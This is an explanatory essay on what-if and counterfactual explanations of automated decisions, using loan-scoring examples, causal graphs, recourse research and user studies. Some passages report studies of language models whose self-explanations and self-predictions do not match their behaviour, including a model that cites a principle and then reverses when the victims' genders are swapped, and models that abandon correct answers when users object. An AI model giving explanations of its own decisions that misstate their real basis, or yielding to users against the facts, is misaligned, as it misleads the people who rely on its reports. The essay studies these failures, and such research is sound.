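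Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, published in November 2024, had less encouraging results. The experiment found no significant improvement in people's decisions, and participants made only limited use of the evidence. Miller had warned that if people ignore explanations of a recommendation, they may also ignore evidence, especially since weighing it takes more effort than accepting an answer.

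Le and colleagues may have reduced that problem in the earlier experiment by asking participants to explain their choice in writing after each question, which probably made them look at the evidence more closely. All three groups had to do this, so the writing alone can't explain the differences between them. But the hypothesis group had the most evidence to read, and may have gained the most from a reason to read it. Comparing the same tool with and without the written explanations would show whether the benefit depends on them.

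## What a changed output says about why the model decided as it did

Someone who changes an input and sees a different output may feel that they have found the reason for the original one. The applicant whom the first lender refused at a score of 24 might argue as follows:

1. She raised the income in her profile from £30,000 to £36,000.
2. She kept her savings and her missed payments the same.
3. The decision changed from "refused" to "approved".
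4. Therefore, her income made a difference to the decision.
5. Therefore, her low income is the reason for the refusal.

She can soundly conclude that her income made a difference. The program processed the same profile twice with only her income changed, so nothing else could have altered the decision. (If a model's answers vary from run to run, she needs enough runs to rule out chance.) This is better evidence than scientists usually have for causal claims about people. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) makes a similar point about bias. Nobody can establish whether an employer would have made one particular decision differently without knowing the candidate's gender, but a program can process the same application again with that information removed.

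The claim is also narrow, since it covers only this profile and this program and leaves out any causes outside the model. Calling her low income *the reason* goes further, because it suggests that income stands out from the other inputs or that she now knows the rule behind the refusal. Whether one test can support that depends on what we require of an explanation.

### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

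The best case for treating what-if tests as explanations comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In his account, as *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) summarises it, an explanation shows why an outcome occurred rather than some alternative by answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward is concerned with changes made by interventions, which *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes as a perfected form of experimental manipulation. A what-if test comes very close to that ideal when the software changes one input and holds the rest fixed.

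But Woodward also requires an invariant generalisation, a rule connecting causes to outcomes that still holds when someone changes the causes. The loan formula is such a rule, and anyone who has it can work out the decision for any profile. One test gives the applicant only one answer. If she sees only decisions, that answer fits all three rules below, although they lead to different answers to her other questions.

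| What if she had... | The loan formula | Approve if income is at least £36,000 | Approve if income is at least £36,000 and savings are at least £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an income of £36,000? | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| savings of £5,000? | Approved | Refused | Refused |
| an income of £36,000 and no savings? | Refused | Approved | Refused |

Her income makes a difference under all three rules, but only under the middle one is it the whole story.

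*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* adopts Woodward's account and concludes that isolated examples of changed profiles are not enough to explain a model's decision. They don't show how important each cause is compared with the others, how the output changes as an input rises, or whether the causes interact. In the paper's example, Mr Jones learns that he needs a salary of $35,000. He might need only $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA, but he couldn't learn this from the explanation.

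On this view, a what-if test gives part of an explanation, and further tests can add to it. An applicant who can see her score and finds that every extra £1,000 of income adds one point, whatever her savings and missed payments, has worked out much of the formula. If the model were a neural network, she might find a rule that holds only for profiles close to her own. That rule would still answer some of her questions, as long as she didn't apply it to everyone.

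### When either of two problems is enough

A fourth lender refuses anyone who has missed two or more payments and anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their annual income. Our applicant has missed two payments and owes £15,000, which is half her income. As with the lender that refused applicants for being young or for missing payments, either problem is enough for a refusal, so she would still be refused if she fixed only one. She might then conclude that neither problem mattered, which would leave the refusal unexplained.

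Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined. A changed output shows that an input mattered, but the applicant is wrong to conclude from an unchanged output that an input was irrelevant, because something else may have been enough to produce the same result. The standard that Wachter and colleagues borrowed from the philosophy of knowledge has the same problem. If a fact explains a decision only when the decision would have changed without it, neither the missed payments nor the debts explain this refusal.

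Woodward's account can handle this case because it covers the whole pattern of answers, in which each problem makes a difference once the other is gone. A helpful letter from the lender would mention both problems, since an applicant who read only about her missed payments might clear them, apply again and be refused again.

### When several changes would each reverse the decision

If the lender refused only people with both problems, fixing either one would get our applicant approved. The five-line argument would then prove equally well that her missed payments are the reason for the refusal and that her debts are. She couldn't attribute part of the refusal to each problem, because fixing either one would reverse the whole decision. Telling her "We refused you because of your debts" would be incomplete, since a friend with the same debts and no missed payments could get a loan. A complete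 answer has to mention the combination.

The inputs to the original loan formula don't interact, but more income, more savings or a clean record would each reverse its refusal. Knowing what comparison a person has in mind can shorten such a list. If our applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved her friend, who had also missed two payments, the missed payments can't explain the difference. If she asks why it refused her when it had approved her a year earlier, the answer is whatever has changed since then.

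Software that generates explanations needs a fixed method for choosing between such changes. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) presents a system that explains the behaviour of automated homes and offices. Where possible, it leaves out changes that the user can't make, such as different weather, and it never proposes more than three changes at once. It then ranks the remaining options, favouring those that involve few changes, recent conditions, unusual events and few side effects. These are sensible criteria for choosing useful advice, but none of them measures how much a condition contributed to the behaviour being explained.

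### Different programs that always agree

Suppose two programmers write software for the fourth lender, which refuses applicants for either missed payments or debts. One program checks for missed payments first, the other checks debts first, and both stop as soon as they find grounds for refusal. They give the same decision for every profile, so no number of what-if tests could tell them apart. Yet each program refuses our applicant based on the factor it checks first, without reading the other.

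On Woodward's account, both programs' decisions have the same explanation in terms of her details, because they depend on those details in the same way. The programs differ in how they would respond if somebody interfered with their steps. If the database of debts went offline, the program that checks missed payments first would still refuse her, while the other could not reach a decision. Editing her profile can't reveal this difference, and here Hoque and Mueller have a strong case that tools limited to inputs and outputs leave out the "why". The order of the checks may not matter to an applicant who only wants a loan, but it does matter to a regulator who has forbidden the lender to consult debt records.

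### Naming the rule or naming a change

Software that follows written rules can record which rule it applied. In an example from Trapp and colleagues, one rule turns on a lamp after 5 p.m. and another turns it on after sunset. When both conditions hold, removing either one would leave the lamp on. But only the higher-priority rule fires, and the system can report which rule that was.

An explanation can instead name a change that would have altered the output. For the same lamp, Trapp and colleagues give the explanation "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." This appears to be wrong under the priorities they list. The rule that turns the lamp off in an empty room ranks between the two rules that turn it on, so the higher of those two would still override it. Running the system with an empty room would have exposed the mistake.

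Trapp and colleagues interviewed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, for about 15 minutes each to find out which kind of explanation people prefer. Participants saw six scenes in which automation did something confusing. For each scene they ranked three options: an explanation that named the rule's conditions, one that named a change that would have led to a different result, and no explanation. In one scene the lights in a room were at 70%. The rule-based explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the other was that the lights would be at 100% if somebody had connected a device to the projector. Someone who read only one of these explanations would miss the factor named in the other.

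Neither kind won overall. Participants ranked the rule first slightly more often, but they also ranked it last more often. Their preferences depended on the situation:

- Under time pressure, they tended to prefer the rule.
- They preferred a change when they wanted to alter what the system was doing, especially if the change was one they could make themselves.
- People who had said beforehand that they liked short explanations and solutions favoured changes, and those who liked longer explanations and reasons favoured rules.

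Participants rated the language of the rule-based explanations much higher than that of the explanations that named a change (4.24 on average, compared with 2.94). The explanations that named a change came from a stiff template, so better wording might narrow that gap. Average content ratings were 3.53 for rules and 3.65 for changes, a difference too small to mean much with 17 people. The rule-based explanations did best in the first two scenes, so participants may have needed time to get used to explanations that named a change. The study measured what participants liked and did not test what they understood.

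### Evidence from inside a neural network

A neural network has no written rules that researchers could read, so they look for evidence of its steps by changing its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, activation patching. Researchers run a language model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", copy the activations from one point in the Rome run to the same point in the Paris run, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on information at that point. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model they had trained to state whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change its answer. Patches that strongly affected the model's answer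 also tended to affect its statement about the hint, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without a constraint that kept its original answers stable. This suggests that the answer and the statement drew on many of the same internal steps, which a comparison of outputs could not have shown. But patching is also a what-if test, so if either of two parts of a network is enough to produce an answer, changing one of them may alter nothing. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

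### Asking a language model what it would have answered

Instead of editing the prompt and running it again, a user can ask a language model, "Would you have approved this applicant if her income had been £36,000?" The answer is a prediction of what the model would do and may be wrong, whereas running the edited prompt shows what it does with the changed profile.

Christian and Mazor compared the two. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person from an existing dataset, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and wrote versions of each for two genders and four races, making 520 prompts in all. They also ran each decision with race and gender removed to see what the model actually answered without that information. They then measured how far its other answers were from this one, using the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A gap of 1 means the odds differ by a factor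 of about 2.7.

| Prompt | Average gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gap, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Model told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Model asked what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Asking the models what they would have decided produced answers much further from the truth than leaving race and gender in the prompt did. A gap that large shows that the models estimated their own answers poorly, but it wouldn't necessarily change a "yes" to a "no", because the odds may have been overwhelming to begin with.

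Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked what they would have decided without the information, Qwen used the tool in only 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. When the researchers supplied a copy's verdict, both models mostly followed it, and their answers came closer than their guesses had to the decisions they made when the information was absent.

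### Can a model name the change that would alter its output?

An applicant may want to know which change would be enough to reverse a decision, and this is harder to predict than the effect of a given change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on this. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each profile had two to four inputs, so the researchers could run every combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

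Each model had to change a profile so that its own prediction would reverse, and then made a prediction for the new profile in a separate conversation. In the income task, the changed profiles reversed the prediction 97% of the time on average. But the changes were often far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer is correct, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the model's decision changes.

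When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest sufficient change, the success rate in the income task fell to 36%, and the models now tended to change too little. Across all models and tasks, they found the smallest change only 15% of the time. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain this, because o3 made no errors in a separate test of comparing distances between profiles. Chance variation doesn't explain it either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways, 91% of that model's failed changes failed every time.

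The separate conversation matters in such tests because the original answer can affect the model's response. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that a model's answer to its own changed question depends heavily on whether the original answer is still in the conversation. In one example, a model had to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26.

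Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report better results for large models. They asked ten models to edit short texts as little as possible so that the models' own labels would change. In one task the models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and in the other they judged whether one statement followed from another. Averaged over three ways of asking, the largest model in each of two families succeeded in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the task, and the smallest in 4% to 51%. Each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

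The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier study. Almost any system that labels reviews will change its label if "dull" becomes "engaging", so a model can succeed without any specific information about itself. Finding the exact income or age at which its own prediction changes is harder. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the edits kept, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. In their sample review, the model replaced all three criticisms with praise, so a reader couldn't tell which of them had mattered. They conclude that such edits are useful evidence about a model's behaviour but do not give direct access to its reasoning.

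### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

A model may also predict its behaviour correctly because it knows how AI systems usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They asked each model to predict, for example, how often it would give up a correct answer in different academic subjects when a user objected, and compared the predictions with its actual behaviour. Across nine such tests, the average correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated slightly better with each model's own behaviour, at 0.28, and the average behaviour of other models correlated better still, at 0.53.

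Training may help models describe their own behaviour accurately. In the hint experiment by Guo and colleagues, the training slightly changed the model's behaviour, so some of the statements it had learned from were out of date. Where its old and new behaviour differed, the model's statements matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. Li and colleagues found that models trained to predict the effect of removing part of an input were generally better at predicting their own responses than other models were.

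Researchers disagree about whether such results show that a model has special access to its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tasks it examined, a simple statistical formula using only the input did as well as the model's own report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another objection, that models are better at predicting systems similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and suggests that any such ability is narrow and unreliable.

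A model's explanation of one answer can still help predict its other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models answered questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas and explained their answers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, then predicted how each of the 18 would answer when up to two details of a person's profile changed, or when a dilemma changed. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they had read the explanation, depending on which model wrote it. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models.

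In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

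## From the model's output to outcomes in the world

When our applicant edits her profile and reruns the lender's model, she can read the new output as a forecast of what would happen if she really made the change. The forecast could be about the lender's decision or about whether she would repay the loan. A what-if test is much better evidence about the decision than about repayment.

### The decision and the repayment

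The lender's formula makes the decision, so a real change to an input has the same effect as an edit on the screen. If our applicant has £5,000 in savings when she next applies, she will score 30 and get the loan, provided her income, her missed payments and the lender's formula haven't changed.

A change that would get an applicant a loan today may not be enough by the time they have made it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. They cite a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat an explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. Without such a promise, someone who spends two years saving £3,000 may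 still be refused because the threshold has moved.

The formula does not determine whether a borrower repays. Suppose the lender gives points for savings because past borrowers with more savings repaid more often, and that most of them had saved by spending less than they earned. If our applicant gets the £3,000 from her brother instead, the formula will still approve her, but her spending won't have changed.

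At best, a model trained on past borrowers can estimate how often people with a given profile repaid. When a loan applicant edits her profile in the model, the new output is based on people who already had the edited profile, and they may differ from her in ways the lender never recorded.

### Observing a value and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities directly affect which others. In this simple graph for the loan, careful budgeting affects both savings and repayment:

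savings ← careful budgeting → repayment

This graph has no arrow from savings to repayment, so in it savings have no effect on repayment. Savings still predict repayment because both depend on budgeting. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, half of them careful budgeters.

| Savings | Careful budgeters who repaid | Others who repaid | All who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 or more | 380 of 400 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
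| Less than £5,000 | 95 of 100 (95%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

Within each group, people with high and low savings repaid equally often. But a model whose only input was savings would learn the difference in the last column, and its estimate would rise by 15 percentage points when our applicant entered her brother's money.

Researchers write the 90% as P(Y | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among people whose X has the value x. They write the probability of Y if somebody *set* X to x as P(Y | do(X = x)). Setting X overrides whatever normally determines it, so in the graph it removes every arrow that points to X. If a benefactor topped up everyone's savings to £5,000, having £5,000 would no longer be a sign of careful budgeting. The repayment rate would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%. It would also be 82.5% if somebody reduced everyone's savings to £1,000, so savings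 have no causal effect on repayment.

Both probabilities are averages of the two groups' repayment rates, but with different weights:

P(Y | X = x) = sum over groups of P(Y | X = x, group) × P(group | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = sum over groups of P(Y | X = x, group) × P(group)

Careful budgeters make up 80% of the people with high savings, which gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. They make up only 50% of all borrowers, which gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

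The calculation with "do" works here because budgeting is the only common cause of savings and repayment. A lender that doesn't know who budgets carefully can't do this calculation, no matter how many records of savings and repayments it collects. In reality, savings can also help a borrower make payments during a month without pay, so the 15-point difference would probably combine the effect of savings with the influence of budgeting. A model could predict repayment accurately without separating the two.

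### Where the gap comes from

An unrecorded common cause, like careful budgeting, can make a model's response differ from the effect of a real change. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives an example from car insurance, in which defensive drivers tend to own minivans. The model has data on minivan ownership but not on how defensively people drive. A reckless driver could therefore buy a minivan, get a better risk rating and go on driving recklessly. If enough drivers did this, minivans would no longer indicate safe driving, and a retrained model would stop giving their owners better ratings. A gap between the model and the world can therefore make the model's future decisions harder to predict.

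An input may instead be an effect of the outcome. Suppose a model uses a patient's temperature to predict whether they have an infection. Because the infection causes the fever, a drug that brings down the fever will lower the predicted risk without treating the infection.

In the pneumonia model, a history of asthma stood in for prompt care, which the data didn't record:

asthma → prompt care → survival

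The asthma led to the care, but owning a minivan did not make the driver cautious. The low risk the model predicted for patients with asthma was therefore accurate as long as the hospital kept treating them the same way.

Changing one input may also change others that the model uses. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a team that wants to increase its rice harvest and has a model that predicts the yield from altitude, temperature and other conditions. The model might predict a larger yield for a higher field. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the higher field will also be colder, and the predicted improvement may disappear. Unlike the other three problems, this one can make the forecast of the model's own output wrong.

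### Following a change through to the other inputs

Suppose our applicant gets a pay rise of £4,000. In a held-fixed edit, her income rises to £34,000 and her savings stay at £2,000. Her score is 34 + 4 − 10 = 28, and the lender refuses her. A knock-on edit also includes the effect of the pay rise on her savings. If she puts aside £500 of every extra £1,000 she earns, her savings rise to £4,000. Her score is then 34 + 8 − 10 = 32, and the lender approves her.

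Each extra £1,000 of income is now worth two points, one for the income and one for the savings it produces. She therefore needs a rise of only £3,000 to reach 30 points, half the £6,000 calculated with savings held fixed.

The same method works for more complicated graphs. Karimi and colleagues describe it in three steps, which for our applicant are:

1. Use her present situation to work out what is particular to her. If savings = 0.5 × income + a personal amount, all in £1,000, then 2 = 15 + the personal amount, so hers is −13. It covers everything besides income that affects her savings, such as her rent.
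2. Set her income to the new value, 34.
3. Recalculate whatever income affects. Her savings become 17 − 13 = 4, and her score becomes 32.

The method assumes that the personal amount stays the same. If the rise came with a move to a more expensive city, her rent would go up and the personal amount would fall. Suppose she earned £6,000 more but spent all her savings on the move. Changing only her income in the model gives a score of 30 and an approval, but her actual score would be 36 + 0 − 10 = 26. Ignoring knock-on effects can therefore make a change look either less or more useful than it is.

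Karimi and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. If the balance stays the same, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000. If 30% of any extra salary goes into the bank, $85,000 is enough, because the balance rises to $28,000. They prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual explanation produces the profile it describes only if the changed inputs don't affect any others.

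### Actions instead of edits

A person can't simply change a number in a profile. They have to do something, such as find a new job, and the action may affect several inputs at once. Barocas and colleagues argue that people who rely on counterfactual explanations often make four assumptions without noticing:

- a change to an input corresponds to a clear action in the real world;
- software can compare changes to different inputs by looking only at how the training data are spread;
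- the explanation can ignore the rest of the person's life;
- the model stays the same over time, responds steadily in one direction as an input rises, and has only two possible outputs.

They illustrate the trouble with actions using a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose the score is income in thousands of pounds plus twice the number of years in the current job, and approval requires 40 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in his job for three years scores 36.

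| | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £30,000 | 3 | 36 | Refused |
| Edit: higher income only | £34,000 | 3 | 40 | Approved |
| Edit: longer employment only | £30,000 | 5 | 40 | Approved |
| Action: takes a better-paid job | £35,000 | 0 | 35 | Refused |
| Action: stays a year and gets a rise | £32,000 | 4 | 40 | Approved |

If the lender told him only that he needed £34,000, he might not know that length of employment mattered. He might then change jobs, earn more than £34,000 and end up with a lower score than before. Staying in his job for a year would get him the loan, even though his income and length of employment would both still be below the figures in the two edits.

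The other assumptions can fail too. A model might favour people who have been in their jobs for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would lose the advantage. Or he may leave his job because he wants another employer's health insurance more than the loan. An applicant who would accept only a low interest rate learns little from an explanation of how to qualify for a loan at a high one.

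Barocas and colleagues see a partial remedy in tools that let people explore changes for themselves, since people know their own circumstances better than the lender does. The drawback for the lender is that enough tests can reveal the model. If our applicant could see the score and knew that her lender's formula was a simple weighted sum, she could work out all the weights from four runs.

Karimi and colleagues instead have software search for the *action* that would change the decision with the least effort. The software has to account for which inputs a person can change directly, such as a bank balance. Others, such as a credit score, change only as a result of something else, and a few, such as race, can't change at all. The software also has to account for whether an action replaces the usual causes of an input or adds to them. For example, a greenhouse replaces the effect of altitude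 on temperature, while borrowing money from a relative adds to a person's savings without ending their habit of saving.

This distinction can change the decision on an application. Suppose our applicant gets a £2,000 rise, saves half of it and borrows £1,000 from her brother. Her savings rise from £2,000 to £4,000, and her score is 32 + 8 − 10 = 30. If the software treated the borrowed money as *setting* her savings to £3,000, it would cut the link between income and savings, and so leave out the £1,000 she had saved from her rise. It would then give her a score of 28 and wrongly predict a refusal.

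Karimi and colleagues tried their method on a set of German credit records. The model rated one 32-year-old man, who had $1,938 of credit to repay over 24 months, as risky. Under the older kind of search, which holds the other inputs fixed, the advice was to wait six years. Under the new method, it was to apply a year later for $800 less, which according to their graph would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 people whom the models had rated as risky, the older advice took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

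These figures depend on the causal graph, in which the amount of credit affects the repayment period. Karimi and colleagues chose the arrows and estimated the strength of each one from the data. They also proved that if the causal model is right, their recommendations never require more effort than the older ones. The experiment therefore estimates how much effort people would save if the graph were correct, but doesn't test whether it is. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. They add that a held-fixed search also depends on unstated causal assumptions, either that the inputs are independent or that people can hold them steady without effort.

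Even a correct graph of the inputs would make only the forecast of the decision more reliable, not the forecast of the outcome. If borrowing from her brother were the easiest way for our applicant to get the loan, the method could still recommend it. König and colleagues therefore also require a recommended action to improve the outcome itself. In a simpler version, the software may recommend changes only to causes of the outcome, so it could advise a driver to change how they drive, but not to buy a minivan.

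The stricter version requires a full causal model, including how the inputs produce the outcome, and assumes the inputs predict the outcome perfectly. No lender can predict repayment perfectly, and König and colleagues say that extending their results to uncertain cases needs more research. They also note that a real improvement may not be enough when what applicants want is scarce. If a lender has money for 100 loans and every applicant becomes more reliable, it may raise the threshold.

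### When to hold everything else fixed

A held-fixed edit is the right test for an auditor who wants to know how the model itself works. In the knock-on edit, £4,000 of extra income raised our applicant's score by eight points. An auditor who read this as the weight of income would get two points per £1,000, while the held-fixed edit gives the correct weight of one point per £1,000.

An auditor can test whether a model responds directly to an applicant's gender by changing the gender and nothing else. To also change whatever would follow from a different gender, the auditor would need a theory of how the applicant's education, career and income would have differed, and two auditors with different theories could get different results from the same model. Changing only the gender avoids this problem but can miss indirect effects. For example, a model that ignores gender but penalises career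 breaks may still disadvantage women, and this test would not reveal it.

König and colleagues conclude that auditors and people who want advice need different explanations. An explanation for an auditor should follow the model as faithfully as possible, including its use of minivans. Advice can be more selective, and should consider what people can do and what would really help them. The researchers expect the two kinds of explanation to converge if a model can predict accurately from causes alone, so they encourage companies to record causes where possible.

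Our applicant might object that she asked how to get a loan, and that leaving out her brother's money serves the lender more than her. König and colleagues reply that recommending such changes is bad for both sides, because the changes might no longer work once the model is retrained and because people who want robust advice want to improve. As a compromise, they propose offering auditors' explanations to anyone who asks, with guarantees only for changes that improve the outcome.

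Somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvements, and Barocas and colleagues worry about how much power this gives the company. A lender that chooses the advice could steer applicants towards the interest rate that earns it the most. One of their suggestions is a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. A what-if tool at least lets applicants try changes that the lender would prefer not to suggest.

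### Changes that take time and measurements that move together

A pay rise increases savings gradually. If our applicant saves £2,000 over the year after her £4,000 rise, her score will be 28 on the day of the rise, 30 after six months and 32 after a year. The held-fixed edit correctly predicts her score if she applies at once, and the knock-on edit correctly predicts it if she applies a year later. An interface that shows either result should therefore also show the date it applies to.

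*Towards Realistic Models of Change* extends causal graphs so that software can account for how long changes take when it estimates how demanding an action is. Whether a person can act on advice may depend on how soon it has to work. The paper also presents evidence, from partly artificial data, that advice which ignores time may worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups.

The cursor interface in the same work has no causal graph, which avoids imposing a false one, but users have to remember the knock-on effects themselves, including those that involve inputs they haven't thought about. A graph would account for these effects, but it would require assumptions that often can't be tested.

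Doctors face the same difficulty with linked measurements. According to *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, changing a patient's blood pressure in a what-if test while holding heart rate constant may give inaccurate results. Making the heart rate on the screen follow the blood pressure, as it did in past patients, would not always fix this. If one drug lowers both and another lowers blood pressure but raises heart rate, the automatic link would be right only for the first. To compare treatments, a doctor therefore needs to select the drug, and the software needs data on how each drug affects both measurements.

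### An interface built on a causal graph

Hoque and Mueller built their tool, Outcome-Explorer, around a causal graph that users can see and operate. The graph is itself the model, whereas in most of the tools described so far the model is separate from any graph of the world. Each arrow has a strength estimated from data, and the software calculates the outcome from the quantities whose arrows lead directly to it.

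Experts build the graph in one part of the tool. An algorithm proposes a set of arrows, and the experts can add, remove or reverse them. Non-experts receive the finished graph and can't edit its arrows. They set values by turning a knob at each input or typing a number, and can compare two profiles shown in different colours.

In the housing example, the graph predicts the typical house price in an area. Highway access and the amount of industry affect property tax, which affects the price. If a user leaves property tax alone, the tool calculates it from highway access and industry. If the user sets the tax to 300, the tool blurs the arrows leading to it to show that they no longer have any influence. Better highway access then can't change the price through the tax. Clicking a small cross removes the fixed value and restores the arrows.

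The tool also has a "realism meter", which rates profiles from "rare" to "common" to guard against ones that hardly ever occur. The software sorts the data into clusters of similar profiles and calculates the probability that a new profile belongs to a given cluster. But the published formula only compares the clusters with one another, so a profile far from all of them could still get a probability near 1, and count as common, if it were much closer to one than to the rest. With only one cluster, every profile would count as common. Even a reliable meter would show only how unusual a profile was, not whether a person could reach it or what would happen if they did.

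Hoque and Mueller tested a simplified version, without the meter, on 18 people with no expertise in machine learning. Participants had tasks such as lowering the price of a house from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. (The prices come from an old dataset.) Each person used both the causal graph and a display based on SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The SHAP display had boxes for changing the inputs and charts showing each input's contribution. The researchers used a housing dataset and a diabetes dataset, and varied the order.

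They were especially interested in changes that could not affect the outcome, such as improving highway access while holding constant everything through which it could affect the price.

| Average | SHAP display | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to inputs that could not matter | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Own rating of understanding (1–7) | 4.34 | 6.11 |

With the graph, participants made 47% fewer changes to inputs that could not matter, and rated their understanding higher. The total number of changes, the time taken and trust did not differ significantly. Hoque and Mueller attribute the similar totals to people with the graph spending more effort on the inputs that did matter. Their averages give this little support, since subtracting the changes that could not matter from the total leaves 7.06 changes with SHAP and 7.21 with the graph. The average total was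 about two and a half changes lower with the graph, but totals varied so much between people that a study of this size could easily miss a real difference.

The fall from 5.68 to 3.00 shows that participants could read the graph. They could see from a blurred or missing arrow that an input had no influence, whereas SHAP users had to infer this from a contribution of zero. Some SHAP users kept changing such inputs because they thought these might indirectly affect other inputs. This was a sensible guess about real neighbourhoods, but it was wrong about the calculation on the screen, where fixed values had blocked those effects. In the tool's own graph, highway access affects property tax unless somebody fixes the tax.

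Both displays made their predictions with the same causal model, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting it. It could not show whether a causal model forecasts real changes better than an ordinary one. No one tested whether the graph was true either, for example by comparing its predictions with house prices in a town after it raised its property tax. The tool reports how well a graph fits the data, but graphs with different arrows can fit equally well. The expert in the housing example, an invented engineer, therefore relies on his own knowledge to decide that distance from the city affects industry and not the reverse. Hoque and Mueller also warn that unrecorded common causes can make an arrow look stronger or weaker than it is.

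Three machine learning researchers who tried the full tool suggested adding disclaimers, because an arrow is a stronger claim than a correlation and may not hold outside the task at hand. One of the 18 non-experts, a college student, said after the session, "I think I now have a much better understanding of housing prices." The student had drawn a conclusion about houses, although the study had measured how well participants used the graph.

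## How people come to read a model's responses as real causes

The student's remark about housing prices was an easy mistake to make. In everyday life, people often judge what caused an event by imagining how it could have gone differently, and a what-if test produces a statement of that kind. "With better highway access, the model would have predicted a higher price" is close in wording to "Better highway access raises the price."

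### "If only" thoughts

Psychologists call an imagined alternative to what happened a counterfactual. In the research review *Counterfactual Thought*, Byrne (2016) writes that people use counterfactuals to explain the past and prepare for the future, among other things. Someone who thinks "If only I had left earlier" after missing a train has identified a possible cause and decided what to do next time.

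In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) showed how much a known alternative can affect a causal judgement. They asked 367 undergraduates to imagine being an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle who has to choose between two legal painkillers. The runner takes the better-known drug, suffers nausea and fatigue, and misses a bronze medal by a tenth of a second. Some students then read that other athletes had taken the newer drug without side effects, some that those athletes had suffered the same side effects, and the rest read nothing about other athletes. The students rated how far the choice of drug had led to the defeat, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (the most important cause).

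| What students read about the newer drug | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It had no side effects | 6.23 |
| Nothing | 5.25 |
| It had the same side effects | 4.26 |

The runner took the same drug and finished fourth in every version of the story. It still made sense for the students to give different ratings, because they were judging the runner's choice of drug, which makes no difference when both drugs are equally bad. But in the story, other athletes had actually taken the newer drug, while the higher salary a model returns for an edited profile is a prediction, not a salary someone has earned.

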